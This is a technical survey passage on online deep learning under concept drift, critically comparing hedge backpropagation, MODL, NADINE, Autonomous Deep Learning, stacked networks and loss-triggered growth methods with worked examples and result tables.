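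Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, studied networks whose units replace negative values with zero. For W weights and L layers, the largest possible VC dimension lies between

$$c\,WL\log(W/L)\quad\text{and}\quad C\,WL\log W,$$

where c and C are constants. Capacity therefore grows with depth even if the number of weights stays the same.

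The bank's network has 5,441 weights in three layers, including the output. With C = 1 and logarithms to base 2, its VC dimension is about 200,000. At Δ = 0.00001, the drift bound is 2.4, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. A bound of 0.1 would require a window of about 46 million payments, or 38 years of the bank's data, with almost no drift in that time.

Such figures are far too pessimistic. For ResNet-50, with 25.6 million weights and 50 layers, the same formula gives about 30 billion. That is more than 20,000 times the 1.28 million images in its usual training set, yet the network classifies new images well.

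One reason is that VC dimension covers the worst possible weights. To prove their lower bound, Bartlett and colleagues built networks that store arbitrary labels in the binary digits of the first layer's weights and use later layers to read them. Gradient descent on real payments is very unlikely to produce such a network.

Worst-case bounds also don't account for how simple the data may be. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) shows how simpler data can lower the error bound when the task is only to estimate how often each of k outcomes occurs. The general bound on the statistical error is √(k/r), which equals 1 for k = 10,000 merchants and r = 10,000 payments. If 100 of those merchants share 99% of the payments equally and the rest share 1%, a bound that accounts for this gives 0.11. Mazzetto's algorithm estimates the distribution's complexity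 from the data while it chooses a window. The theorem does not cover neural networks, but it suggests how a large model could need much less data than its capacity implies.

For flat boundaries, a wide gap between the classes has a similar effect. Ma and colleagues show that if the input vectors and the boundary's weights are scaled to length one, and no example lies within a distance γ of the boundary, the best achievable excess error is of order √Δ/γ, whatever the number of features. With 10,000 features, γ = 0.1 and Δ = 0.00001, this is 0.03, compared with 0.32 for the formula based on VC dimension.

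This may help to explain why pretrained networks can adapt with little data. If pretraining has already separated the classes widely in the last hidden layer, training a new output unit is easy. Even without a wide gap, freezing the hidden layers greatly reduces the capacity that recent data have to control. In the bank's network, the output unit draws a flat boundary on 64 hidden values, so its VC dimension is 65 instead of about 200,000. At Δ = 0.00001, the drift bound falls from 2.4 to 0.16, provided the hidden layers were trained on other data. However, the approximation error may rise because the frozen layers cannot learn new features.

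## Choosing depth during the stream by hedge backpropagation

An engineer can put off deciding part of a network's capacity until the stream is running. Sahoo, Pham and colleagues (2017) introduced hedge backpropagation for this purpose in *Online Deep Learning*. It trains a deep network with a classifier at every hidden layer and gives more weight to the classifiers that have predicted better.

### Why the best depth changes during a stream

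A deep network can represent more complex functions than a shallow one, but it learns more slowly in a single pass over the data. The gradient often shrinks as it passes back through many layers, so the early layers hardly change. Useful information in the inputs can also get lost as it passes forward through layers whose weights are still close to random.

In conventional training, an engineer tries several depths and keeps the one with the lowest validation error. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a stream has no validation set. Even if it did, the best depth would depend on when the engineer measured the error, because deeper networks catch up with shallower ones as more examples arrive.

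They showed this on Higgs, a stream of five million simulated particle collisions, where the task is to recognise those that produce a Higgs boson. The table shows error rates at different stages, taken from the 2018 published version of Sahoo and colleagues' paper. Layer counts include the output layer, so the bank's network from earlier sections would have three layers.

| Layers | First 0.5% of the stream | 10–15% | 60–80% | Whole stream |
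|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35.84% | 27.97% | 26.68% | 27.24% |
| 4 | 37.21% | 27.75% | 26.17% | 26.88% |
| 8 | 38.08% | 27.94% | 26.13% | 26.82% |
| 16 | 45.50% | 28.31% | 26.42% | 27.31% |

Over the first 25,000 examples, the 16-layer network's error was almost 10 points higher than the 3-layer network's. By the 60–80% stage of the stream, the 16-layer network's error was slightly lower than the 3-layer network's, and the 8-layer network had the lowest error.

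These results are strong evidence that shallow networks learn faster, but weak evidence that great depth eventually helps. The 8-layer network's late lead over the 4-layer network was only 0.04 points, which could easily be chance. On a synthetic stream labeled by a network with eight hidden layers, the 4-layer network was still ahead at the 60–80% stage, with an error of 38.76% compared with 38.88% for the 8-layer network.

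The lack of a validation set is also less of an obstacle than Sahoo and colleagues suggest. Prequential error can serve the same purpose, and a bank that stores labelled payments can test several depths on last month's data. But both approaches require training several networks, whereas hedge backpropagation compares depths within one network, whose classifiers share their early layers.

### One training step

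Suppose the network has L hidden layers. Each layer l computes its output h from the layer before it, starting from the input x. A classifier attached to that layer turns h into class probabilities f, and the network's prediction F is a weighted average of all the classifiers' probabilities:

$$h_l=\sigma(W_l h_{l-1}),\qquad f_l=\mathrm{softmax}(\Theta_l h_l),\qquad F(x)=\sum_l \alpha_l f_l.$$

W and Θ are the weights of the hidden layers and the classifiers, respectively, σ is the nonlinear function, and softmax converts scores to probabilities. The depth weights α start equal and always sum to 1.

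When the true label arrives, the method computes a separate loss ℓ for each classifier. It then takes a gradient step on the weighted sum of these losses:

$$\Theta_l\leftarrow\Theta_l-\eta\,\alpha_l\nabla_{\Theta_l}\ell_l,\qquad W_l\leftarrow W_l-\eta\sum_{j\ge l}\alpha_j\nabla_{W_l}\ell_j.$$

Each classifier learns only from its own loss. A hidden layer learns from the losses of the classifier attached to it and every deeper one, since their predictions all depend on it. The first hidden layer therefore receives gradients from all the classifiers, including the shallowest, whose gradients pass through few layers, while the last hidden layer receives a gradient only from the classifier attached to it.

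Finally, the method updates the depth weights in three steps:

$$\alpha_l\leftarrow\alpha_l\,\beta^{\ell_l},\qquad \alpha_l\leftarrow\max\!\left(\alpha_l,\frac{s}{L}\right),\qquad \alpha_l\leftarrow\frac{\alpha_l}{\sum_j\alpha_j}.$$

The first step is the Hedge algorithm, which Freund and Schapire published in 1997 for combining several experts' advice. Here the experts are the classifiers at different depths. The discount β lies between 0 and 1, so a larger loss shrinks a classifier's weight more. The second step imposes a minimum weight, and the third rescales the weights to add up to 1 again.

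Sahoo and colleagues used β = 0.99 and s = 0.2 with a 20-layer network, which has 19 hidden layers of 100 units and so 19 classifiers. These settings give a minimum weight of about 0.01. Deep classifiers predict badly at first and quickly lose weight. Because α also multiplies their gradients, they would almost stop learning if α fell close to zero. At the minimum weight, a classifier still learns at about 1% of the nominal learning rate.

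The maximum depth and the width are still fixed, and only the influence of each depth changes.

### Two depths whose losses swap

Consider a network with just two classifiers, one shallow and one deep. The shallow one has a loss of 0.3 on every example and the deep one a loss of 0.7. With β = 0.99 and equal starting weights, the first update gives

$$0.5\times0.99^{0.3}=0.4985,\qquad 0.5\times0.99^{0.7}=0.4965.$$

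After normalization, the shallow classifier's weight is 0.501 and the deep classifier's is 0.499. Each example multiplies the ratio of the deep weight to the shallow one by 0.99^0.4, or about 0.996. After 100 examples the deep classifier's weight is 0.40, and after 1,000 it is 0.018.

If the concept then changes and the two losses swap, the ratio grows by the same factor by which it used to shrink. Without a minimum weight, the deep classifier therefore needs as many examples to catch up as it spent falling behind. With s = 0.2 and two hidden layers, the minimum is 0.1. The deep classifier reaches this minimum after about 550 examples, so it can always catch up within about 550 examples.

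| Examples before the swap | Deep weight at the swap, no minimum | Examples to catch up, no minimum | Examples to catch up, minimum of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.40 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 1,000 | 550 |
| 10,000 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 10,000 | 550 |

The minimum weight also raises the average loss from 0.30 to 0.34 while one classifier is clearly better, because the other still has a tenth of the weight. In the 20-layer network, the 18 classifiers other than the best one always share at least about 19% of the weight.

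In practice, the losses at two depths seldom differ by as much as 0.4. Most of the bank's payments are easy to classify, so the average losses might differ by only 0.001. The ratio of the two weights would then take about 69,000 payments to change by a factor of two, or roughly three weeks at 100,000 payments a month. If labels arrive a month late, the weights also reflect which depth worked best a month ago.

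### What the Hedge guarantee covers

Hedge has a mathematical guarantee about its regret, which is its total loss minus that of the best single expert:

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_l\alpha_{t,l}\,\ell_{t,l}-\min_l\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_{t,l}\le\sqrt{T\ln N}.$$

T is the number of examples and N is the number of experts. For 19 classifiers and five million examples, the bound is about 3,800, or less than 0.001 per example. This bound assumes that β is chosen to suit the length of the stream. With β fixed at 0.99, the standard calculation gives about 0.0013 per example, which is still very small.

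Sahoo and colleagues present hedge backpropagation as an effective way to find the optimal depth automatically. But its guarantee is much weaker under drift than it sounds, because it compares Hedge with the best single depth for the whole stream, not with a learner that changes depth when the concept changes.

Suppose the losses in the example swap after 10,000 examples and the stream ends after 20,000. Either depth alone has an average loss of 0.50. Hedge without a minimum weight also averages 0.50, because it relies on the wrong classifier for almost the whole second half. This satisfies the guarantee, but a learner that switched immediately would average 0.30. The minimum weight lowers the average to about 0.35, but the original guarantee does not cover this improvement. Fixed Share, a related algorithm that Herbster and Warmuth published in 1998, redistributes a little weight at every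 step and has a guarantee relative to a sequence of experts that changes occasionally.

The "best single depth" in the guarantee means the best classifier inside the hedged network. The guarantee would still hold if a separately trained 4-layer network did better than all of these classifiers. The bound also does not apply directly to the cross-entropy loss that Sahoo and colleagues used for training, because it assumes losses between 0 and 1. Cross-entropy has no upper limit and equals 4.6 when a classifier gives the true class a probability of 1%. The support for hedge backpropagation is therefore mostly experimental.

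### Results with and without drift

Sahoo and colleagues built two drifting streams of 4.5 million examples with 50 features each. Randomly initialised networks generated the labels, and the concept changed abruptly one third and two thirds of the way through. In the first stream, the original concept returned at the end. In the second, the last concept was new, and the middle one came from a network with six hidden layers instead of eight. A third synthetic stream used a single concept, generated by a network with eight hidden layers. The table shows error over each whole stream.

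| Method | First drifting stream | Second drifting stream | Stream without drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge backpropagation, 20 layers | 40.82% | 36.72% | 38.96% |
| Best fixed depth (3 or 4 layers) | 41.12% | 37.05% | 39.19% |
| Plain gradient descent, 20 layers | 48.37% | 48.69% | 46.37% |
| Gradient descent with momentum, 20 layers | 42.83% | 38.39% | 39.69% |
| Best linear model | 43.4% | 42.5% | 40.5% |

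Hedge backpropagation had the lowest error on all three streams with drift, and also on Higgs and two other streams without drift. The comparison was fairly demanding because it included the best fixed depth, which nobody would know in advance, and because Sahoo and colleagues tuned the learning rate for the competing networks.

Hedge backpropagation led a network of well-chosen depth by only 0.30 and 0.33 points on the drifting streams. The depth didn't need to be chosen very precisely, since networks with three, four and eight layers all came within about 0.6 points of hedge backpropagation. The lead was not clearly larger under drift, as it was 0.23 points on the synthetic stream without drift and 0.61 on Higgs.

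The plain 20-layer network did much worse, but it also did badly when the concept never changed, so drift was not the main cause. On the second drifting stream, the standard deviation of its error across runs was zero to three decimal places. This suggests the network never learned anything useful and made the same constant prediction in every run.

Much of this failure was due to slow optimization. Momentum adds a decaying sum of past gradients to each step, without changing the architecture or the functions it can represent. Together with a lower learning rate, it closed 73% of the gap between the plain network and hedge backpropagation on the first drifting stream and 86% on the second. A 20-layer network could therefore predict much better on these streams, but plain gradient descent failed to find suitable weights.

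The strongest result is that hedge backpropagation protects against choosing far too much depth. Sahoo and colleagues varied the number of layers on Higgs:

| Layers | Plain gradient descent | Hedge backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 26.96% | 26.21% |
| 16 | 27.31% | 26.18% |
| 20 | 29.27% | 26.18% |
| 30 | 47.67% | 26.23% |

The depth weights help explain this stability. At first, the classifier after one hidden layer had the most weight. Classifiers 4 to 5 layers deep gained weight by the 10–15% stage of the stream, and those 5 to 7 layers deep by the 60–80% stage. Even then, the deepest classifiers had little weight. The method seems to have worked with 20 layers largely by relying on the first seven.

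Sahoo and colleagues plotted these weights only for Higgs, which has no drift, so it is unclear whether the weights shifted toward shallower classifiers after each change in the drifting streams. They describe hedge backpropagation as adapting quickly to drift, but the errors in the table are averages over millions of examples, so a short burst of errors after a change would barely affect them.

The drifting streams are also artificial. Each has two abrupt changes separated by 1.5 million examples, which gives any method a long time to recover. Neither has gradual drift, delayed labels or a rare class.

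### Later tests of hedging

The original experiments take some work to repeat because the paper's code, LIBOL's *Online Deep Learning*, needs old versions of the Keras and Theano libraries. The code links to an independent PyTorch version, but Sahoo and colleagues had not tested it. Other researchers have nevertheless used the method on new data.

*Aux-Drop* (Agarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) handles streams in which some input features are missing at any given moment by temporarily switching off the hidden units tied to those features. The paper applies this method to both a hedged network and an ordinary network that predicts only from its last layer. The table shows average error over 20 runs with about a quarter of the inputs missing.

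| Dataset | Examples | Hedged network | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 1,000 | 30.0% | 31.3% |
| Synthetic benchmark (svmguide3) | 1,243 | 23.9% | 23.9% |
| Gamma rays in telescope images | 19,020 | 29.1% | 28.3% |
| Income from census data | 32,561 | 20.6% | 22.5% |

Hedging was clearly better on the census data but worse on the gamma-ray data. *MODL* (Valkanas, Oreshkin and Coates, 2024) later reran both versions and found much the same pattern. So hedging does not reliably beat a fixed depth, at least on small streams.

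Valkanas and colleagues also confirmed that a hedged network's error barely depends on its maximum depth. On the Higgs dataset with half of the features missing, the error was 42.8% with 5 layers, 42.7% with 11 and 42.8% with 20.

The common implementation of hedge backpropagation sends a separate gradient back from every classifier, so a network with 19 hidden layers needs 1 + 2 + … + 19 = 190 layer computations per example. Adding up the weighted losses first and sending back one combined gradient gives the same update with only 19. On one 20-layer network, this cut training time from 63 hours to 9.

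Valkanas and colleagues' main criticism is that hedging slows learning. The depth weights and the network's ordinary weights depend on each other, and they argue that the two updates interfere. In *Robust Online Deep Learning*, slides for a January 2024 talk, Valkanas, Oreshkin and Coates (2024) also blamed the plain layers in Sahoo and colleagues' design. They proposed residual connections, which let a signal bypass some layers so that gradients reach the early layers more easily.

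MODL replaces the single hedged network with three models that train together. The first is a logistic regression with a fast update that needs no learning rate, the second is a network with three hidden layers, and the third is a much deeper network with residual connections. MODL adds up the three models' class scores and converts the total to probabilities. A more confident model can therefore influence the prediction more by producing larger scores, without a separate rule to set its weight.

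The table compares MODL with the hedged version of Aux-Drop on a million examples each from Higgs and Susy, another particle-physics dataset, with 1% of the features missing. It also shows the results after Valkanas and colleagues removed one of the networks.

| Model | Higgs | Susy |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged network | 39.2% | 22.2% |
| Logistic regression and 3-hidden-layer network | 38.7% | 21.7% |
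| Logistic regression and deep residual network | 44.7% | 31.6% |
| All three (MODL) | 36.6% | 21.2% |

These Higgs errors are not comparable with those of Sahoo and colleagues, who used more features and five times as many examples. MODL has the lowest error in the table, and even the combination without the deep network has a slightly lower error than hedging. The deep residual network was useful only alongside the medium one. Residual connections alone evidently did not make a deep network learn quickly from a single pass, although a different learning rate might have helped.

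MODL's lead was much larger on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. The hedged network had an error of 88.9%, barely better than the 90% expected from guessing, while MODL's was 66.1%. Sahoo and colleagues had warned that such image tasks are poorly suited to a single pass through the data, because each class has few examples.

Hedging also requires the engineer to choose a learning rate. On Susy, the hedged network's error ranged from 22.2% to 39.2% as the learning rate varied from 0.00005 to 0.1, while MODL's stayed between 21.2% and 24.2%. Valkanas and colleagues conclude that MODL is better at any reasonable rate. But at 0.05, the rate they used for the hedged network in their main experiments on both datasets, the hedged network had a lower error than MODL, at 39.2% against 42.1% on Higgs and 22.2% against 22.7% on Susy.

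MODL differs from the hedged network in size, architecture and the way it combines predictions, so these results cannot show how much harm hedging itself does. A separate comparison kept MODL's three models and changed only the method of combining them. Weighting independently trained models by their accuracy on the latest 100 examples, which resembles hedging, gave an error of 44.3% on Higgs with half the features missing, compared with 42.3% for MODL's joint training. On the gamma-ray data, however, weighting by recent accuracy did better, with an error of 24.8% compared with 27.5%.

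None of these later datasets has drift at known times. The experiments also do not compare hedged and unhedged versions of the same network with residual connections, normalization layers and a modern optimizer such as Adam. Since momentum alone removed most of the plain network's disadvantage, such a network might well need hedging much less.

### Other ways to weight layers

Some later methods apply layer weighting to a different problem. Lian, Atwood and colleagues (2022), in *Online Deep Learning from Doubly-Streaming Data*, consider a stream whose features change, as when a factory replaces its sensors. The old and new sensors operate together briefly, then only the new ones remain. A classifier for the new features begins with very little data, while the old classifier no longer receives the inputs it needs.

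Their method, OLD3S, uses the overlap to learn how to reconstruct the old features from the new ones. It first compresses both sets of features into a shared, smaller representation, which makes the relation easier to learn from few examples. After the old sensors disappear, OLD3S combines two predictions:

$$f(x)=\lambda_1 f_{\text{old}}(\tilde x)+\lambda_2 f_{\text{new}}(x),$$

where x̃ is the reconstruction of the old features and the λs weight the two classifiers. OLD3S also adjusts the depth of its networks by hedging, because the complexity of the relation between old and new features is unknown in advance. Lian and colleagues motivate this with a small single-pass experiment on CIFAR images, in which deeper networks learned more slowly and a network of depth 10 seemed not to learn at all.

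A bank could face a similar problem if it changed the supplier of its device data. OLD3S might preserve some of what the old fraud model learned, provided that the relation between fraud and the old features stayed the same. If fraudsters changed their methods during the switch, reconstructing the old features accurately would not correct the old classifier.

Hedge weights depend only on past losses, so every example at a given time gets the same mixture of depths. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Online Deep Learning based on Auto-Encoder*, also tried weights that depend on the current input. They trained an autoencoder and used the outputs of its encoder layers for classification. One version attaches a classifier to each layer and uses the Hedge rule to update the weight given to each classifier. The other uses attention, a small learned function that scores each layer's output for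 the current example, and feeds the weighted average to one classifier. Attention could in principle use shallow features for an ordinary payment and deeper ones for an unusual payment. But its scoring function also has to be learned from the stream, and drift can make it outdated too.

*Adaptive Model Pooling for Online Deep Anomaly Detection* (2022) describes a related method that combines attention over layers with a Fisher matrix, which estimates how much each weight matters to the network's predictions. This lets the method use weights from earlier training when it adjusts to new data.

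Other successors address problems that hedging leaves unsolved. According to *Online-BLS* (2025), EODL tries to reduce conflicts between the sub-networks of different depths. CAND trains a pool of networks with different settings and chooses the best, so it can select a learning rate as well as an architecture. This is simpler than hedging inside one network but requires more computation because the candidates do not share layers. *OLC-WA* (2025) argues that the persistent difficulties of online deep learning are a reason to return to simpler models, which are faster and easier to interpret. The small gaps between shallow and deep networks on Sahoo and colleagues' synthetic streams partly support this, but on Higgs the best linear model had an error of 35.3%, compared with 26.18% for hedge backpropagation.

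## Networks that add and remove neurons and layers

Hedge backpropagation adjusts how much each depth contributes to the prediction, but the engineer must still set the network's maximum size in advance. Other methods start with a very small network and add neurons or whole layers while the stream runs. These methods are based on the assumption that a network needs a different capacity when the data change, which is true of only some drifts.

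### When drift needs more capacity

In the earlier example of a moving boundary, a frozen network's error rose to 26%, but the new boundary was as simple as the old one. Gradient steps on new labels can therefore restore the network's accuracy without adding units.

Suppose a network has a single input x, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and one hidden layer of four units that replace negative values with zero. At first the label is positive when x > 0.5. After the drift, the range divides into 16 equal stripes with alternating labels. Each unit can put at most one bend in the network's score, so the score has at most five straight pieces, and each piece crosses zero at most once. The network can therefore change its prediction at most five times across the range, but the labels change 15 times. Its error cannot fall below 5/16, or 31%, however long it trains. Fifteen units would be enough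 for a perfect fit.

The stripes raise R*, the lowest risk the architecture can reach, while the moving boundary leaves R* at zero and raises only the excess risk. The network's error jumps in both cases, so a jump alone does not show that the network needs more units. Better evidence would be that its error stays high after training on the new concept, while a larger network trained on the same examples does better.

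### Autonomous Deep Learning

The network in *Autonomous Deep Learning* (Ashfahani and Pratama, 2018) starts with one hidden layer of one unit and changes its structure based on statistics from the stream. As in a hedged network, every hidden layer has its own classifier, and the prediction is a weighted vote, Σβ_l y_l. When a classifier is correct, its weight β is multiplied by 1 + p, up to a limit of 1. When it is wrong, β is multiplied by p. The factor p rises by 0.001 after each correct answer and falls by 0.001 after each wrong one. Only the layer with the highest weight trains on each batch, and only that layer can gain or lose units.

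To decide on width, the method estimates that layer's expected squared error, assuming normally distributed inputs, and splits it into two parts:

$$\int (C-\hat y)^2\,p(x)\,dx=\underbrace{\big(\mathbb E[\hat y]-C\big)^2}_{\text{Bias}^2}+\underbrace{\mathbb E[\hat y^2]-\mathbb E[\hat y]^2}_{\text{Var}}.$$

Here C is the true label and ŷ the prediction. The hidden units use the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Their average output in the first layer is approximately

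$$\mathbb E[h]\approx\mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{W\mu}{\sqrt{1+\pi\sigma^2/8}}+b\right),$$

where μ and σ are the running mean and standard deviation of the inputs. Passing this average through the later layers gives E[ŷ]. High bias should indicate underfitting, so the method adds a unit when

$$\mu_{\text{bias}}+\sigma_{\text{bias}}\ge\mu_{\text{bias}}^{\min}+k\,\sigma_{\text{bias}}^{\min},\qquad k=1.3\,e^{-\text{Bias}^2}+0.7.$$

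These are the running mean and standard deviation of Bias², and "min" marks their lowest values since the last addition. The rule has the same form as DDM's drift test. High variance should indicate overfitting, so the method removes the unit with the lowest average output when

$$\mu_{\text{var}}+\sigma_{\text{var}}\ge\mu_{\text{var}}^{\min}+2\chi\,\sigma_{\text{var}}^{\min},\qquad \chi=1.3\,e^{-\text{Var}}+0.7.$$

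A new unit temporarily raises the variance, and the factor of 2 keeps the method from removing a unit straight away.

These estimates are poor measures of underfitting and overfitting. Bias² compares the average prediction over all inputs with a single label. If half the examples are positive and the network is always right, its average prediction is 0.5 and Bias² is 0.25 on every example. A network that always outputs 0.5 has the same Bias². To estimate the variance, the method replaces the first layer's E[h²] with E[h]², which is correct only if h never varies.

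Depth depends on a drift detector that compares error rates before and after a cut in the recent data. With n examples before the cut, the method adds a layer when the error rate changes by more than

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}.$$

Ashfahani and Pratama set α to 0.0001, so with 500 examples before the cut, the error must rise by 9.6 percentage points for the method to add a layer. A rise of 8.7 points triggers a warning, and the method saves the batch in case it later needs the data to train a new layer. The new layer starts with one unit and learns from the current batch while the other layers stay frozen. The moving boundary's 26-point jump would exceed the threshold, so the method would add a layer that the new concept does not require.

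Finally, the method looks for redundant layers by measuring how similar their classifiers' outputs are. If two outputs have variances v₁ and v₂ and correlation ρ, the index is

$$\gamma=\tfrac12\left(v_1+v_2-\sqrt{(v_1+v_2)^2-4v_1v_2(1-\rho^2)}\right),$$

which is zero when one output is an exact linear function of the other. If two layers are too similar, the one with the lower voting weight loses its classifier. The layer itself keeps running, because later layers need its output, so this pruning saves less computation than the term suggests.

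### Adding a layer to a standard network

When classifiers vote, the older ones still contribute while a new layer learns, but a standard network has only one output, which depends entirely on the last hidden layer. *Automatic Construction of Multi-Layer Perceptron Network from Streaming Examples* (Pratama, Za'in and colleagues, 2019) describes NADINE, a method that grows such a network and can also predict numbers instead of classes. Its rules for width are almost the same but apply only to the last hidden layer. After a drift alarm, NADINE inserts a layer of one untrained unit just before the output, so the output then depends on the earlier layers only through that unit.

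NADINE limits the damage with a memory of selected examples. It stores inputs that are unusual but not extreme, falling between the 99% and 99.9% limits of a fitted normal distribution. It also stores examples near the decision boundary, where the top class has less than 55% of the combined probability of the top two. The new layer trains on these examples together with the current batch. This is a form of replay, so some stored labels may be wrong after real drift.

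The second safeguard, "soft forgetting", gives each layer its own learning rate. The rate is at most 0.01 and approaches zero as the average correlation between the layer's units and the labels falls. At a correlation of 0.1, the rate is below 0.00001, so the layer is practically frozen. This protects old features but also prevents a layer that has become irrelevant from learning new ones.

A simpler safeguard would be to add capacity without changing the network's function. In the bank's network, for example, a new layer of 64 units could start by copying the 64 values it receives. Those values are never negative, so the new units would pass them on unchanged, and every prediction would stay the same until training changed the new layer.

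Pratama and colleagues tested their safeguards on SEA, a synthetic stream with abrupt drifts. The full method was 92.2% accurate, compared with 88.1% to 89.4% without the memory and 86.2% to 88.9% without soft forgetting. However, the runs without a safeguard also used different drift detector settings, and the full method was not tested with those settings, so the drops cannot be attributed to the missing safeguards alone.

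### The argument for depth over width

Pratama and Wang (2019), in *Deep Stacked Stochastic Configuration Networks for Lifelong Learning of Non-Stationary Data Streams*, explain why they answer drift with depth. Their network is a stack of complete classifiers. Each one receives the original inputs, shifted by a random projection of the previous classifier's predictions:

$$X_D=\lambda X+a\,Y_{D-1}P_{D-1}.$$

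Here λ weights the inputs, P is a random matrix, and a scales the shift. A drift alarm adds a classifier to the top of the stack, and only that classifier continues to learn. Its hidden units have random parameters, which makes training fast. Since each classifier has its own objective, training a new one does not erase what the others have learned.

The argument for adding layers has three steps: a model underfits after drift, the remedy for underfitting is more capacity, and depth adds capacity more efficiently than width. The moving boundary is a counterexample to the first two steps, because the old weights fit the new concept badly but the same architecture could fit it with new weights.

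The third step relies on a theorem from *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (Eldan and Shamir, 2015). The paper constructs a function of d inputs that a network with two hidden layers can represent with a width of order d^(19/4). A network with one hidden layer cannot approximate it beyond a fixed accuracy unless its width grows exponentially with d. The function depends almost entirely on the input's distance from the origin. Two hidden layers can first add up the squared inputs and then apply a function to the total. One hidden layer can only add up functions that each vary in a single direction, and in high dimensions it needs a huge number of directions.

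Depth can also help with the stripes. A layer of two units can fold the range of x in half, so each further layer roughly doubles the number of stripes. Four such layers, with eight units in total, can produce 17 stripes, while a single hidden layer would need at least 15 units.

But these results show only that some functions need far fewer units in a deep network, and nothing suggests that drift tends to produce them. They also don't show that gradient descent would find the right weights in one pass over a stream. For the bank's 18 inputs, d^(19/4) is about 900,000 units, even ignoring the theorem's constants, whereas Autonomous Deep Learning and NADINE start a new layer with one unit. The theorem is also about standard networks, and Pratama and Wang's stack has a different structure.

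Pratama and Wang also cite work showing that deep networks can divide the input space into many more linear regions than shallow ones. Eldan and Shamir point out that counting these regions does not directly give a lower bound on a shallow network's approximation error.

The stack also gets deeper partly by design. Its drift test becomes less strict as examples accumulate, with α rising to as much as 0.09. At that value, with 500 examples before the cut, a 4.9-point rise in error is enough to add a classifier, about half the rise that Autonomous Deep Learning requires. Pratama and Wang relaxed the test over time because deep networks need more data, which is a reason to add depth whether or not the stream drifts.

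### Comparisons with fixed networks

Autonomous Deep Learning and the stacked network were each compared with fixed networks of roughly equal size in prequential tests. The table shows accuracy on five streams that both papers used. Hyperplane drifts gradually, the RFID task is to locate tagged objects on a rack, and Susy is the simulated particle data from the previous section.

| Stream | Autonomous Deep Learning | Its fixed network | Stacked network | Its fixed network |
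|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA | 92.8% | 92.5% | 91% | 92% |
| Hyperplane | 92.3% | 92.0% | 91% | 92% |
| Weather | 74.5% | 71.4% | 80% | 72% |
| RFID | 99.1% | 99.1% | 99% | 99% |
| Susy | 78.3% | 51.2% | 77% | 54% |

On the two synthetic streams with deliberate drift, SEA and Hyperplane, growing the network made almost no difference. The largest gaps between growing and fixed networks were on Susy, where the fixed networks did little better than guessing. One had 637 units over 23 layers, and the other had 29 units over 11 layers, fewer than three per layer. Plain networks that were too deep also failed in the hedging experiments on streams without drift, so these gaps probably come from a badly chosen shape. A shallow, wide network with as many units would have been a fairer comparison.

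In its own tests, Autonomous Deep Learning matched or beat the fixed network it was compared with on all nine streams. On seven of them, both networks averaged one hidden layer of about the same width, and the lead was at most 3.1 points. Growing a network can therefore find a workable width without a search. But on the weather data, where its lead was largest, the method trailed two other growing methods, both ensembles that scored over 78%, by more than it led the fixed network.

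NADINE also built deeper networks on two streams that Pratama and colleagues list as stationary than on their four drifting classification streams. It averaged 4.1 layers on Susy and 3.4 on Hepmass, both particle-physics streams, but only 1 to 1.2 on the drifting streams. The detector may have responded to fluctuations in learning, and long streams also give it more chances to raise a false alarm.

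Pratama and colleagues compared NADINE with fixed networks of similar capacity only on numerical prediction tasks. On a stock index, NADINE's root mean square error was 0.080, compared with 0.089 for the fixed network. On household electricity use, its errors for the three predicted quantities were 48% to 82% higher than the fixed network's, which is hard to reconcile with their phrase "slightly inferior". On data from a ship's propulsion system, NADINE predicted one of the two quantities better and the other slightly worse.

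Pratama and Wang attribute their stack's advantage on real data partly to its hidden units, which they expect to handle noise better than ordinary ones. Comparing the stack with a single classifier of the same kind tests the effect of depth more directly. With separate training and test data, the stack scored 81% on the weather stream and the single classifier 69%, even though the single classifier had more units. On Hyperplane, both scored 92%. The weather gap may not be due to depth, because removing the stack's weighting of input features while keeping all its layers also reduced its accuracy to 69% in the prequential test.

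### Growth triggered by the loss

Some newer methods monitor the training loss instead of the error rate. *LACE* (Tathe, 2026) widens one layer of a classifier by one unit when the loss on a new batch exceeds 2.5 times its average over the last 50 steps. It also adds a unit if the average loss stays above a fixed limit. New units start with small random weights and train with the old ones. After adding a unit, the method waits at least 60 steps before adding another. LACE needs the true class to compute the loss, although Tathe describes it as needing no labels. It does not need a label for when the data switch to a new domain, such as from news to poetry.

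The experiments introduced new domains of text one after another. The table shows final accuracy, with the width of each network in brackets.

| Data | LACE | Fixed at the starting width | Fixed at the maximum width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 synthetic domains | 99.9% (64 to 73) | 99.8% (64) | 99.9% (84) |
| 50 synthetic domains | 67.6% (8 to 38) | 43.4% (8) | 88.4% (48) |
| Wikipedia, Python code, then chat | 79.6% (32 to 34) | 66.7% (32) | 82.1% (128) |

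In the first test, LACE added nine units, all near the arrival of a new domain. The narrow fixed network also learned all ten domains almost perfectly, so the loss rose because the data were new. Tathe instead treats a sharp and lasting rise in loss as a sign of insufficient capacity. Switching off the added units after training lowered accuracy by 3 points, so the network had come to use them, although it could have done nearly as well if it had never added them.

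The test with 50 domains is better evidence for the premise, because eight units were clearly too few. LACE closed 54% of the gap between the two fixed networks, less than the 73% that Tathe reports. Choosing 48 units at the start would have been much better than growing the network.

The result on real text is harder to explain, because two extra units raised accuracy by 13 points even though 32 should be plenty to separate three kinds of text. The fixed network scored 66.7%, which is what it would get by learning two of three equally common domains and missing the third. Perhaps its units had become hard to retrain while the new ones had not, which would be a loss of plasticity rather than a lack of capacity. Testing a network fixed at 34 units from the start would have helped distinguish these explanations, but Tathe did not test a fixed network of LACE's final width in any of the three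 experiments.

In *Grow-Prune-Freeze Networks*, France and Daescu (2026) use nearly the opposite signal, adding a layer when the loss stops improving. Their method also removes small weights that have not been consistently large during training and freezes layers whose weights have stopped changing. They designed it for a simulated robot that follows an odour to its source in shifting wind.

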